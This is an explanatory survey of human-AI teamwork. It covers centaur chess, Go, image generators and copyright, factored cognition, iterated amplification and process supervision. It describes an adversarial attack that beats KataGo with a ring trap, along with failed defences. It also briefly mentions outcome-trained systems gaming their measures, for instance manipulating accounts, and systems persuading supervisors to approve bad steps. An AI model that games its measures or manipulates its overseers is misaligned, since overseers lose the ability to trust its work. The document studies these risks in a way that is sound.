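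Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in 2022, says his contribution is planning. In one game of the final, he manoeuvred for 38 moves to force his opponent to advance a pawn one square, though the game still ended in a draw. He believes no computer would have found the sequence, which is plausible because its benefit lay far beyond the depth engines usually search.

Edwards also drew all but two of his other games in the final. He won one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew, so the wins that decided the world title didn't come from finding better moves. Morrow had said in 2018 that draws were becoming more common because players prepared so deeply and had in effect solved some openings. He predicted that within 25 years a careful player with a strong engine and a good database would never need to lose.

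Günes's missed win shows that an engine can reject a good move because it has not searched far enough, and that a person can help by choosing where it searches. Modern engines search much further, but none can examine every continuation. Sceptics therefore go too far when they conclude that people add only computing time. They argue that engines are so much stronger than people that a move an engine would not consider is probably bad, so people should not interfere. Morrow's old computer is also some evidence against the idea that computing power decides everything, although with so many draws even an old computer may be enough to avoid losing.

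Some critics accept that people contribute but deny that the contribution is chess skill. One reader of the interview wrote that Morrow might be good at examining many computer lines, but called this data science, not chess ability. That skill would still count as a contribution to a human-AI team. The reader's view also fits the finding that ordinary chess skill did not predict success with engines.

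Results alone can't now show whether people improve on the engine's analysis, because when both sides play well enough to draw, a person who improves it slightly gets the same half point as one who copies it. A better test would have leading correspondence players face an engine run by a novice, with the same hardware and the same number of days per move. The games would start from positions in which one side already has a slight advantage, so that better play is more likely to affect the result. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to think the best players still improve the analysis a little, mostly in the opening, but rarely enough to change a result.

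### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs overtook people much later in Go than in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, so researchers could watch a whole profession react to a superhuman program.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The professionals' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody in the records had made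 in the same situation, and these novel moves became better.

The people in the study played alone, so their improvement is evidence of learning from AI rather than synergy. Some of it may come from memorising the program's openings, which would count as better play and, at first, as novelty. A program of the same kind also judged the moves, so players who imitated such programs would score well, but these programs beat all human players, so their judgement of a move is the best available. The comparison before and after AlphaGo can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained, although a change this large soon after the programs appeared is hard to explain without them.

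DeepMind also tried having professionals play alongside AlphaGo. At an event in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, Gu Li and Lian Xiao each partnered with a copy of the program, alternating moves with it. Lian's pair won. On the same day, five professionals played together against AlphaGo, consulting each other on moves, and lost.

Pair Go is a poor test of synergy. Neither pair played against AlphaGo alone, so the result shows only which pair played better that day. The rules also forced the person to choose every second move for the team, even when the program would have chosen a better one, whereas a centaur in chess can accept the engine's move whenever there is no reason to do otherwise. Players in pair Go must anticipate a partner who may not follow up their plans. A pair is therefore probably weaker than the program alone.

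### A weakness in a superhuman program

KataGo, a free program, is far stronger at Go than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat it without building a stronger program. They trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and reinforcing whatever led to wins. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

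The attacker won with a trap rather than good play. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and lost so many stones that it lost the game.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, with no computer help while he played. A post in the forum discussion *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines* relays his comment to the Financial Times that the program did not react even when the encirclement was nearly complete, though a human player would easily have spotted it. It took another program to find the attack, and millions of ordinary games between people and Go programs had not made the weakness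 widely known.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train an attacker, train KataGo against it, and repeat this many times. The other was to replace KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, in case the original design caused the weakness. The defences helped against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

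So training a program on examples of a mistake did not teach it the general rule that would prevent the mistake. A person who understands that a surrounded ring of stones can die will recognise the danger in an unfamiliar position. Working with KataGo, that person could overrule it in these cases and otherwise let it choose the moves. Such rings are rare against ordinary opponents, so the team's average result would be about the same as KataGo's, but the person's corrections could decide nearly every game against an opponent who knew the attack.

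### Which lessons apply to other work?

An engine has access to everything relevant to a game of chess or Go. The position is on the board, the rules never change and everyone agrees what counts as winning. In most jobs, people know things the AI has not been told, and someone has to decide what a good result is. The classroom stock managers, for example, improved on a language model's orders partly by noticing that some deliveries had never arrived. A chess player has no such information to add, so people may remain useful for longer in other work than they did in chess.

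Programs also improve at games by playing themselves millions of times and learning from a clear result. A lawyer or a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, or never find out. Late or missing feedback slows the AI's progress and makes it harder to tell when the person has stopped helping. Chess players could watch the centaurs' advantage shrink from one tournament to the next. A hospital or a company without a similar record could keep a person in the team long after their corrections started doing more harm than good.

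The ways people helped in centaur teams are more likely to carry over to other work than the size of their contribution. They prepared in advance, learned where each engine was unreliable and decided what it should analyse more deeply. A programmer or scientist working with AI agents similarly has to choose which approach to try and when to abandon it. People can do this without being better than the AI at the task itself, which may be why amateurs could contribute. In chess, though, engines eventually became so strong that even this help made little difference.

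Chess is also a poor guide to how long such a partnership will last elsewhere. In chess, the interim that Licklider predicted lasted less than 20 years, from the match in León to the freestyle tournament in which an engine finished ahead of every centaur.

The KataGo attack matters most for work where someone has a reason to look for an AI's weaknesses, such as detecting fraud or defending a computer network. A high average score offers little protection in such work, because an opponent who finds one reliable weakness can use it every time. Adding a person helps only if that person knows what the weakness looks like, has time to step in, and doesn't tend to trust the program just because it is nearly always right.

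## What do artists and image generators each contribute?

An artist who works with an image generator decides what to make and which results to keep, and the generator fills in most of the visible detail. Artists who adopt these tools publish more pictures, and their audience likes the pictures more, but the pictures become less original on average. The main studies don't show that an artist and a generator together make better art than either would alone, partly because a picture, unlike a game of chess, has no final score.

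### From rules to prompts

The British painter Harold Cohen began writing AARON, a program that made drawings, in the early 1970s, and worked on it until he died in 2016. He wrote rules for closing a shape, for placing one figure in front of another and, later, for drawing plants and people. AARON applied the rules with some random variation, so it produced drawings Cohen had not planned. He coloured many of them by hand until he managed to write rules for colour too. AARON did not learn from other artists' pictures. Everything it could do came from Cohen, and he could change its rules if he disliked a result.

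Modern generators such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E learn from huge collections of pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and refines it in steps towards something that fits the user's written description, called a prompt. Nobody wrote a rule for how it draws a hand, so an artist can't correct a hand by changing a rule. Artists influence the picture mostly by describing, choosing and revising.

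### The working loop

Suppose someone wants a picture of a cat in a robe smoking a pipe, an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). The person first decides what the picture is for, perhaps a book cover or a joke birthday card. AI has no part in this decision unless the person asks it for ideas.

Next, the person writes a prompt and may add a reference image, such as a rough sketch that fixes the composition. The generator produces several candidate images, often four. Each starts from different noise, so the same prompt gives different pictures. The generator also fills in everything the prompt leaves open. *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the cat prompt did not mention the animal's breed, colouring, size or pose.

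The person picks the most promising candidate, or rejects them all. If the cat looks right except for its paw, some programs let the person mark the paw and have the model redraw only that area. The person chooses what to change, and the model determines how the new part looks. The person repeats these steps until they are satisfied or give up.

Generating repeated candidates can change the artist's intention as well as the picture, because an unexpected candidate may give the artist a better idea than the original one. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, distinguish this from a simpler process in which the model only carries out ideas the artist already had. Viewers can rarely tell from a published picture which process produced it.

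### How much depends on the prompt?

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested how much people gain from adapting their prompts to a better model. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 online participants one of 15 target images and asked them to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

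The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured their average similarity to the target with CLIP, a program that represents images as lists of numbers. Similar images have similar lists, and a score of 1 means the lists match perfectly. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

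The researchers ran both groups' prompts through both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. The table shows the gain in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Images from DALL-E 2 | Images from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Switching to the new model while keeping the old prompts gained 0.0084, or 51% of the total improvement. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to better prompts, but this split depends on which change comes first. Switching to the new prompts while keeping DALL-E 2 gained only 0.0020, which could be chance, and upgrading the model after that would account for almost 90% of the improvement. The safer conclusion is that the new prompts helped only when the model was good enough to follow them. The estimate of the prompts' contribution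 on DALL-E 3 is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015.

For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which was the default at the time. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might please someone who wants any attractive picture but doesn't help someone who wants a particular one.

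### What happened when artists adopted the tools

Outside the laboratory, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 people on a large art-sharing platform. The study relied mainly on labels on the works to identify about 5,800 artists who had started using image generators, and compared changes in their output with changes in other artists' output over the same period.

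Adopters posted about 7 extra works in the month they started and 15 in the next, before settling at about 25% more than they would otherwise have produced. The share of views that led someone to mark a work as a favourite also rose, from about 2% before adoption to 3% by the sixth month.

Zhou and Lee found that adopters' work became less novel on average, both in content and visually. To measure the novelty of content, they had one model describe each picture in words and another measure how far the description was from those of earlier works. They measured visual novelty from features of the images themselves. There is weak evidence that adopters' most unusual subjects became somewhat more unusual, but even their most visually unusual works became less unusual.

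Artists chose whether and when to adopt the tools, so a burst of enthusiasm could have made them both try AI and post more. Zhou and Lee tested for this and still found the effects, but such tests can't rule out every difference between adopters and other artists. Favourites measure popularity, and adopters who posted in groups devoted to AI art may have reached viewers who already liked that kind of picture.

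In their follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues asked whether AI helped artists find new subjects. They mapped the works by subject and drew a boundary around all of them, like a rubber band around pins. The works at its corners differed most from the rest. By late 2023, artists using AI had produced more of these works than similar artists who did not use it.

AI users produced more boundary works, meaning pictures that broke new ground, because they made more pictures overall. After Midjourney appeared in February 2022, they produced about 2.2% more boundary works than the other artists, but about 2.1% fewer once the researchers equalised the number of pictures in each group. The tools therefore let artists make more attempts, but didn't make each attempt more likely to break new ground. Both differences are small, most of the artists were hobbyists, and a new subject isn't necessarily interesting.

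### Do trained artists get better results?

Trained artists do slightly better than novices with the same generator. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years of work in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education. Participants used a version of Stable Diffusion, with at most 30 words and two minutes for each prompt, and then chose one of four images.

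In one task, artists and non-artists tried to copy a reference image. In another, they tried to make a picture as different from it as possible, but had to begin with a fixed phrase describing its subject, such as a photo of a grey Mini Cooper. The artists' copies were closer to the original than the non-artists' by 0.03 on the CLIP scale, and their creative pictures were further from it by 0.02. Whether someone was an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in the copying scores and 1% in the creative scores.

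Even this small advantage may not come entirely from training. The artists came from the researchers' own networks, and 22% of them declined payment because they cared more about the science, while the laypeople were paid online participants who may have made less effort. But the task also gave artists little opportunity to use their skills, since they could not revise a prompt after seeing the results or redraw part of an image. They were no better than laypeople at choosing among the four candidate images, but those images were very similar.

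Eisenmann and colleagues also tested an AI-only arrangement, in which GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the image generator. On average, it did about as well as artists using the generator at copying and better than them in the creative task, although artists made the best pictures in both tasks. But the creative score measured only how far a picture was from the reference image, so a dull or ugly picture could score very well.

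Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, used human judges and reached a different result. They showed 27 artists and 26 non-artists abstract shapes and asked them to imagine pictures based on the shapes and draw one by hand. They also had Stable Diffusion make pictures from the same shapes, either with a basic prompt or with one of the participants' ideas added. The 255 judges did not know who or what had made each picture.

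The judges rated the artists' drawings the most creative and the pictures from the basic prompt the least. Adding a person's idea to the prompt closed about half of the gap between the model and the artists, making its pictures roughly as creative as the non-artists' drawings. This suggests that much of the model's weakness was in coming up with ideas. But the participants drew by hand and did not use the generator, so the study can't show what the artists would have achieved if they had chosen and revised its pictures themselves.

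### Do the pictures become more alike?

Zhou and Lee found that average novelty fell, meaning that adopters' pictures became more like earlier work. They suggest that shared add-ons may be partly responsible. Users of open generators can download these small models, each trained to produce a particular character or style, so thousands of people may use the same ones. This would help explain why visual style narrowed even as some artists explored new subjects.

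Pictures can become more similar on average even as their overall range widens. If artists post a thousand new portraits of the same kind of dragon and one picture of something nobody has drawn before, the average picture is less original, but the range of subjects has grown. Someone looking for new ideas may value the unusual picture, if they can find it.

The person using the generator also affects how varied the images are. In the creative task in Eisenmann and colleagues' study, the artists as a group produced more varied images than the laypeople or GPT-4o did with the same generator. Everyone in the study used a generator, so the study doesn't show whether using one made people's images more alike.

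*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model and others did not. Readers rated the first group's stories as more creative, but those stories were more like one another than the second group's were. The same may happen with pictures. Each artist would then have a good reason to use an image generator, even if everyone's use of it made art as a whole less varied.

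### Why synergy is hard to measure

Testing for synergy requires comparable scores for the artist, the generator and the two together. Pictures have no correct answer, so the scores depend on who judges them. In the study of hand drawings, people clearly preferred the human work, but GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant difference overall between human and AI pictures. Its originality ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's. After the researchers gave it examples of human ratings, its ratings became much closer to people's, and it ranked the groups in the same order as people did. Changing the judge can therefore change which side wins, which also makes the pooled averages for creative tasks hard to interpret.

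The standard for judging an image also includes the artist's intention. If an illustrator wants an uneasy picture of a family dinner and the generator produces a charming one, it fails at what the illustrator was trying to do, even if strangers prefer it. Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every participant a target image. That made success measurable, but it also took away one of the artist's main contributions, deciding what to make.

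It is also unclear what counts as the AI working alone. A generator needs a prompt, and a person who writes "a cat" leaves far more of the image to the generator than one who describes the cat's expression, the light and the furniture. If another AI writes the prompt, someone still has to give that AI a goal.

A fairer test would have artists write down what they intend, then make one picture by hand and another with a generator. An AI system would make a picture from the same written intention. The artists and a separate group of judges would rate all the pictures without knowing how each was made. The test would still be imperfect because artists sometimes discover what they want only while working, so a picture that departs from the written plan might be a failure or an improvement.

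### Is the person who writes the prompt the author?

In the United States, authorship determines who can claim copyright in a picture and stop others from copying it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that people can own the parts they create, including their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, a creative arrangement of generated images, and creative changes to those images. But the Office found that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the result to count as its authors.

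The US Copyright Office argues that a prompt conveys an idea, while copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea. When a person asked for a cat with a pipe, the generator determined the cat's breed and pose. In the Office's view, writing more prompts does not change this. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office considers the argument for repeated prompting an appeal to effort, which the Supreme Court has rejected as a basis for copyright.

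The artist Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. He used more than 600 Midjourney prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Allen compares the generator to a camera and cites an 1884 Supreme Court case that recognised copyright in a photograph (Brooks, 2026, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). Allen's case was still pending in November 2026 (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*).

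The comparison with photography is the best reply to the Office. A landscape photographer doesn't make the clouds or place the trees, and may take hundreds of pictures to get one worth keeping, but is still considered the author. If choosing a viewpoint and a moment is enough for authorship, then choosing words, rejecting hundreds of results and recognising the right one might be enough too. The Office can answer that a photographer sees the scene and decides exactly how to frame it, whereas someone writing a prompt can't tell how the generator will fill in the details the prompt leaves out.

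That difference gets smaller as artists gain more control. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the Office expects some works to qualify when the user selects parts of an image and regenerates them. This seems a sensible standard because each local edit leaves the rest of the picture in place, so the artist's decisions accumulate. A new prompt for the whole picture may change things the artist had already settled. By that standard, the number of prompts matters less than how much of each decision survives in the finished work.

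The Supreme Court has not settled this dispute. In March 2026 it declined to hear a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, but Thaler had named his machine as the author, according to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026), whereas Allen claims to be the author himself.

Copyright is also narrower than artistic credit. The artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and museums credit the drawings to him. Someone who directs a generator with a clear purpose can reasonably call the result their art, even if the law lets anyone copy it. But Cohen had a stronger claim to AARON's drawings than most people have to a generated picture, because he also wrote the rules that produced them.

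## How does factored cognition work?

Factored cognition turns a hard question into a tree of easier ones. A worker who can't answer a question asks subquestions, and other workers answer those or split them again. The first worker then uses their answers to reply. Supporters hope that AI models trained on many such steps will eventually answer questions that no single worker could.

### One question worked through

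Suppose a company claims that its iron tablets reduce tiredness, and cites a 30-page report of a trial. In the trial, 100 people took iron, 100 took a placebo, and everyone rated their tiredness on a 100-point scale before and after. No worker reads the whole report. The worker at the top sees the question "Does this trial support the claim?" and a one-paragraph summary, and asks four subquestions.

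| Subquestion | What the worker sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did chance decide who took iron? | The paragraph on forming the groups | Yes, a computer drew lots |
| Did the researchers choose tiredness as their main measure in advance? | The trial's registered plan | Yes |
| Is the difference between the groups larger than chance would produce? | The table of results | Yes. Scores improved by 20 points with iron and 12 with placebo, a difference of 8 (95% confidence interval 2 to 14) |
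| Did enough people finish for a fair comparison? | Two passages on the participants | No. 30 people on iron dropped out and 5 on placebo, and the results leave them out |

The worker who had the question about dropouts split it again. One person counted how many in each group finished, another looked up why the rest had left (mostly stomach pain), and a third checked whether the results included those who left.

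Three of the four answers favour the company. But the top worker notices that the 8-point difference leaves out many people who did badly on iron. She therefore asks how large the difference would be if nobody who dropped out had improved. A worker who sees only the numbers calculates an average improvement of 14 points with iron (70% of 20) and 11.4 with placebo (95% of 12). The difference shrinks to 2.6 points, which could easily be chance, so the top worker replies that the trial gives the claim only weak support.

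The worker who did that last sum didn't need to know it was about medicine. The top worker found the flaw because she saw the dropout figures and the results together, and because the answer about dropouts was detailed enough. If that answer had been only that most people finished, which is true, she would have had no reason to ask more.

Assessing trials is fairly easy to split into steps because researchers already use checklists for it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes a similar procedure for someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one was randomised, involved similar people and had an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If none are left, they loosen the question and search again. Ought calls this far from a great process, but a person could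 do and check each step separately.

### How workers pass on large tasks

A worker with 15 minutes can't read a long report, let alone a list of a million numbers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* solves this with pointers, which are labels, such as "the methods section", that stand for the material itself. A worker can open a pointer to see what it contains or pass it on unopened. Each worker also gets a budget of calls to other workers and decides how much of it to allot to each subquestion.

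With pointers, a tree of workers can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can, because each worker needs to do only one simple step of the program. But the workers still have to find the right procedure, and each of them works for only 15 minutes.

### HCH

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an ideal version of such a tree in 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his thought experiment, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. In effect, Hugh consults a perfect copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he conceded that it had plenty of problems.

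HCH is only as good as Hugh's way of using it. If he always passed the question on unchanged, so would every copy, and nobody would do any work. He has to answer the questions he can and split the others into easier ones.

In this basic version, a copy returns one answer and the exchange ends. Christiano later described strong HCH, in which Hugh can ask a copy follow-up questions and the copy remembers what they have already discussed. Hugh can also tell one copy how to reach another. With this version, the top worker in the iron trial could have gone back to the worker who judged the dropouts instead of giving the figures to someone new.

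Real workers can only approximate this. Hugh can return to any earlier state of a copy, but Ought points out that nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. Ought would instead have a different worker read the notes and continue the work, which loses anything the first worker understood but did not write down.

### Why the copies must be cheap

Suppose every worker asks five subquestions, and the tree continues for four levels below the top. The number of workers is

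1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

If each worker spends 15 minutes, answering one question takes about 195 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $3,900. One more level would raise the total to 3,906 workers and 977 hours. If every worker had 100 assistants, as in the thought experiment described earlier, four levels would take 101 million workers and 25 million hours.

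Working in parallel would save time but not labour. If everyone asked all five subquestions at once, the 781 workers could finish in about 75 minutes. Reusing answers to repeated subquestions would save some labour, but deep trees are practical only if a machine can do nearly all the work.

Errors also become more likely as trees grow. If each of the 781 workers makes a mistake 1% of the time, a typical tree will contain about eight mistakes. Some will be harmless, but if any mistake could spoil the final answer, the tree would be right only about once in 2,500 attempts. Ought therefore wants reliability to grow along with capability. It suggests, among other things, keeping every worker's notes open after they answer, so that later workers can correct them and update the answers that depended on them.

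### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to get the benefit of a huge tree without ever running one. They call it iterated amplification, and it has four steps:

1. A person takes a question and puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, seeing each reply before choosing the next subquestion. The person then answers the original question.
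2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with the current model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

The four steps run at the same time and repeat throughout training. At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. With its help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

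In the iron example, the model might first learn to count dropouts. With those counts, the person could judge whether the comparison was fair, and the model would learn to make that judgement in a single step. Later it might assess a whole trial, then all the trials of iron tablets. If all goes well, the model comes to approximate a very large team of people, although each cycle needs only one level of subquestions.

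Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero learned in a similar way. AlphaZero searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would choose immediately, and the network learned to predict those moves. But the network also learned from the results of its games. Iterated amplification has no outside score, so the model can learn what counts as a good answer only from how the person splits questions and combines replies.

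Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person.

| Task | How the program split it | Times the program was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item lands after up to 63 identical reshuffles of 64 items | Find where it lands after half of them, then continue from there | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the values of those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
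| Find the label that a connected group of points shares | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up the values of all codes that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

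The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times. This is because learning how to split a task is much easier than learning to solve it. Needing fewer examples would matter a great deal if an expert had to provide them.

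The results show that a model can learn reliably from answers affected by its own earlier mistakes. But the program always split the tasks sensibly, and every basic fact it requested was correct. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can split difficult tasks into self-contained pieces without great loss. For example, someone who has never seen a particular physics problem should be able to do any piece of it.

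"Without great loss" is an essential part of the hypothesis. An unlimited number of workers could find a proof by trying every possible sequence of symbols, but this would be useless in practice. If splitting tasks makes an AI system much slower or less capable, developers will build their systems in other ways.

Iterated amplification seems to need a weaker assumption. Christiano and colleagues assume only that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. Their example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can train a model on the long-term results, because each new result takes ten years to arrive. But copies of the model could estimate the costs, look for risks and consider how well each design serves different groups of passengers. Each of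 these tasks can be split further. To estimate a construction cost, for example, one copy might look for similar projects and another might work out how this one differs.

This assumption is demanding because the gain has to recur in every cycle. A team that does 10% better in one cycle gives the model a slightly higher target. The model stops improving once it reaches questions on which extra copies don't help, even if a person with more time could have answered them.

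### Does the system keep the person's aims?

Even if the hypothesis is true, the assembled system might not pursue what the person wants, because the hypothesis is only about capability. A system could split tasks very well and use the results for something nobody intended. It could also do exactly what the person wants without being very capable.

The argument for optimism is that people choose or approve every step, so a bad result would have to come from steps that each seemed reasonable. This can happen because workers can judge only what they understand. Suppose the iron company asks a tree of workers to write an advertisement. One finds the group of patients who improved most, another turns a percentage into a headline, and another shortens the text by removing caveats. Each does an ordinary job honestly, but the advertisement is misleading, and only someone who saw all the pieces could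 tell.

Ought recognises this danger and suggests giving workers a record of the whole tree, which they could examine by splitting it into pieces. It concedes that this may be circular, because workers who can't solve complex problems in pieces may not be able to find faults in a complex tree that way either.

Training adds another risk, because a model might imitate a person's usual answers well and still behave differently in unusual cases. Preserving the person's aims therefore requires careful workers, a way to notice problems that no single worker can see, and models that imitate people closely enough. The toy tasks did not test any of these requirements.

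### Supervising the process or the outcome

Developers can train a system according to how good its final results are, which is called outcome supervision, or according to whether each step is sensible, which is called process supervision. Ought compares process supervision to how engineers designed the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they could not test the design by watching earlier copies succeed.

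A business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to make whatever decisions led to high returns. One trained on process would instead learn to make decisions that a supervisor approved of beforehand, after examining them thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer process supervision. It works even when results arrive too late to learn from, as with a policy whose effects take 30 years to appear. It also gives the system less reason to game how success is measured. An adviser trained on reported profits might learn to manipulate the accounts if that were easier than running the business well. With process supervision, someone would have to approve the manipulation as a sensible step.

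But supervisors can approve bad steps too, especially when a system has learned to make its proposals sound convincing. Process supervision is safer only when people can judge the steps better than the results. Splitting a task into small steps is meant to make this possible.

Outcome supervision has a strong commercial advantage. As Ought acknowledges, developers can nearly always improve a system's score on a given measure by adjusting all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that learned Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Its developers trained all the components together to win, so this one need not represent the game in a way people can understand. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones because they worked much better.

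Some evidence from mathematics points the other way. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for scoring solutions was much more reliable when OpenAI trained it on feedback on each step rather than only on the final answer. OpenAI said it did not know how far this result would extend beyond mathematics, where it is unusually easy to agree on whether a step is correct.

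Another version of the idea is called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. Training rewards the system only for its immediate step, while the supervisor considers the long-term consequences before approving that step.

Iterated amplification is only partly a form of process supervision. People can inspect the subquestions behind each training answer, but the finished model answers directly and may use a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. But it also means that people can't check the finished model's reasoning by reading the steps that produced its training answers.

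### Can people split understanding?

Some understanding may exist only in a mind that holds the whole problem. A student halfway through a calculus textbook has solved hundreds of easier exercises and can often see at a glance which method will work on the next one. If a thousand people who knew only arithmetic each had 15 minutes to work on that exercise, they could look up every definition, but none of them would have the student's sense of which definitions matter, and adding another thousand people wouldn't obviously help.

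A person who knows the whole problem can also contribute information that nobody thought to ask for. The worker who read the results of the iron trial might have heard that its lead researcher had once faked data. The worker would probably have mentioned this in an ordinary meeting about the trial, but saw only a table and didn't know whose trial it was.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that a single thinker also works in steps. To multiply 14 by 23 in your head, you might work out 14 × 20 = 280 and 14 × 3 = 42, then add them to get 322. Harder thinking has a similar structure. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what she enjoys, then what she already owns. A mathematician proves a small result, writes it down and later uses it without proving it again. Nobody has every detail of a long proof in mind at once, so "holding the whole problem" may mean little more than having good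 notes and knowing where to look.

This reply is right that thinking proceeds in steps, but it doesn't show that strangers could take those steps. A single thinker can switch between asking and answering thousands of times, and each answer improves the next question. A worker with 15 minutes can do this only a few times. If each round increased someone's understanding by 10%, to take an illustrative figure, five rounds would multiply it by 1.6 and 50 rounds by 117. A worker in a tree can receive much more from each answer, because a whole branch of workers may have produced it, but still has to know what to ask.

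Workers could also ask for help deciding what to ask, by making "What should we find out first?" a subquestion. This probably works well at the start of a task. Later, the best next question often depends on everything the thinker has learned so far, including hunches that are hard to put into words. Explaining this to a new worker could take longer than finding the question without help. Strong HCH makes it easier because a worker can return to a copy who already knows the background, but the copies still have to communicate in messages.

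Iterated amplification may also avoid part of the objection, since the finished model doesn't have to break problems into pieces. It could develop something like the student's sense of which method to try, but it would have to learn this from answers that a person and several copies of an earlier model produced together. If they can't solve the calculus exercise by breaking it into pieces, the model has no correct answer to learn from.

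Language models already know calculus, so they would start with far more than arithmetic. But they learned it through ordinary training on human writing rather than by splitting questions. The objection therefore matters most for problems that require concepts nobody has developed yet, because no worker or model would start with the understanding needed to choose the right subquestions.

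## Can people solve a problem when each sees only a piece of it?

People who each see only a piece of a problem can sometimes solve it, but in experiments they have usually been slower, more expensive or less reliable than someone who sees all of it. They did best when somebody had left them a clear next step or a short summary of everything outside their piece. Ought ran two of these experiments to test the factored cognition hypothesis, using people as the workers because language models were not yet good enough.

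### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers solve problems in relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for another who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are more than 190 million, so the solver has to find a method and then program it. The website checks answers automatically.

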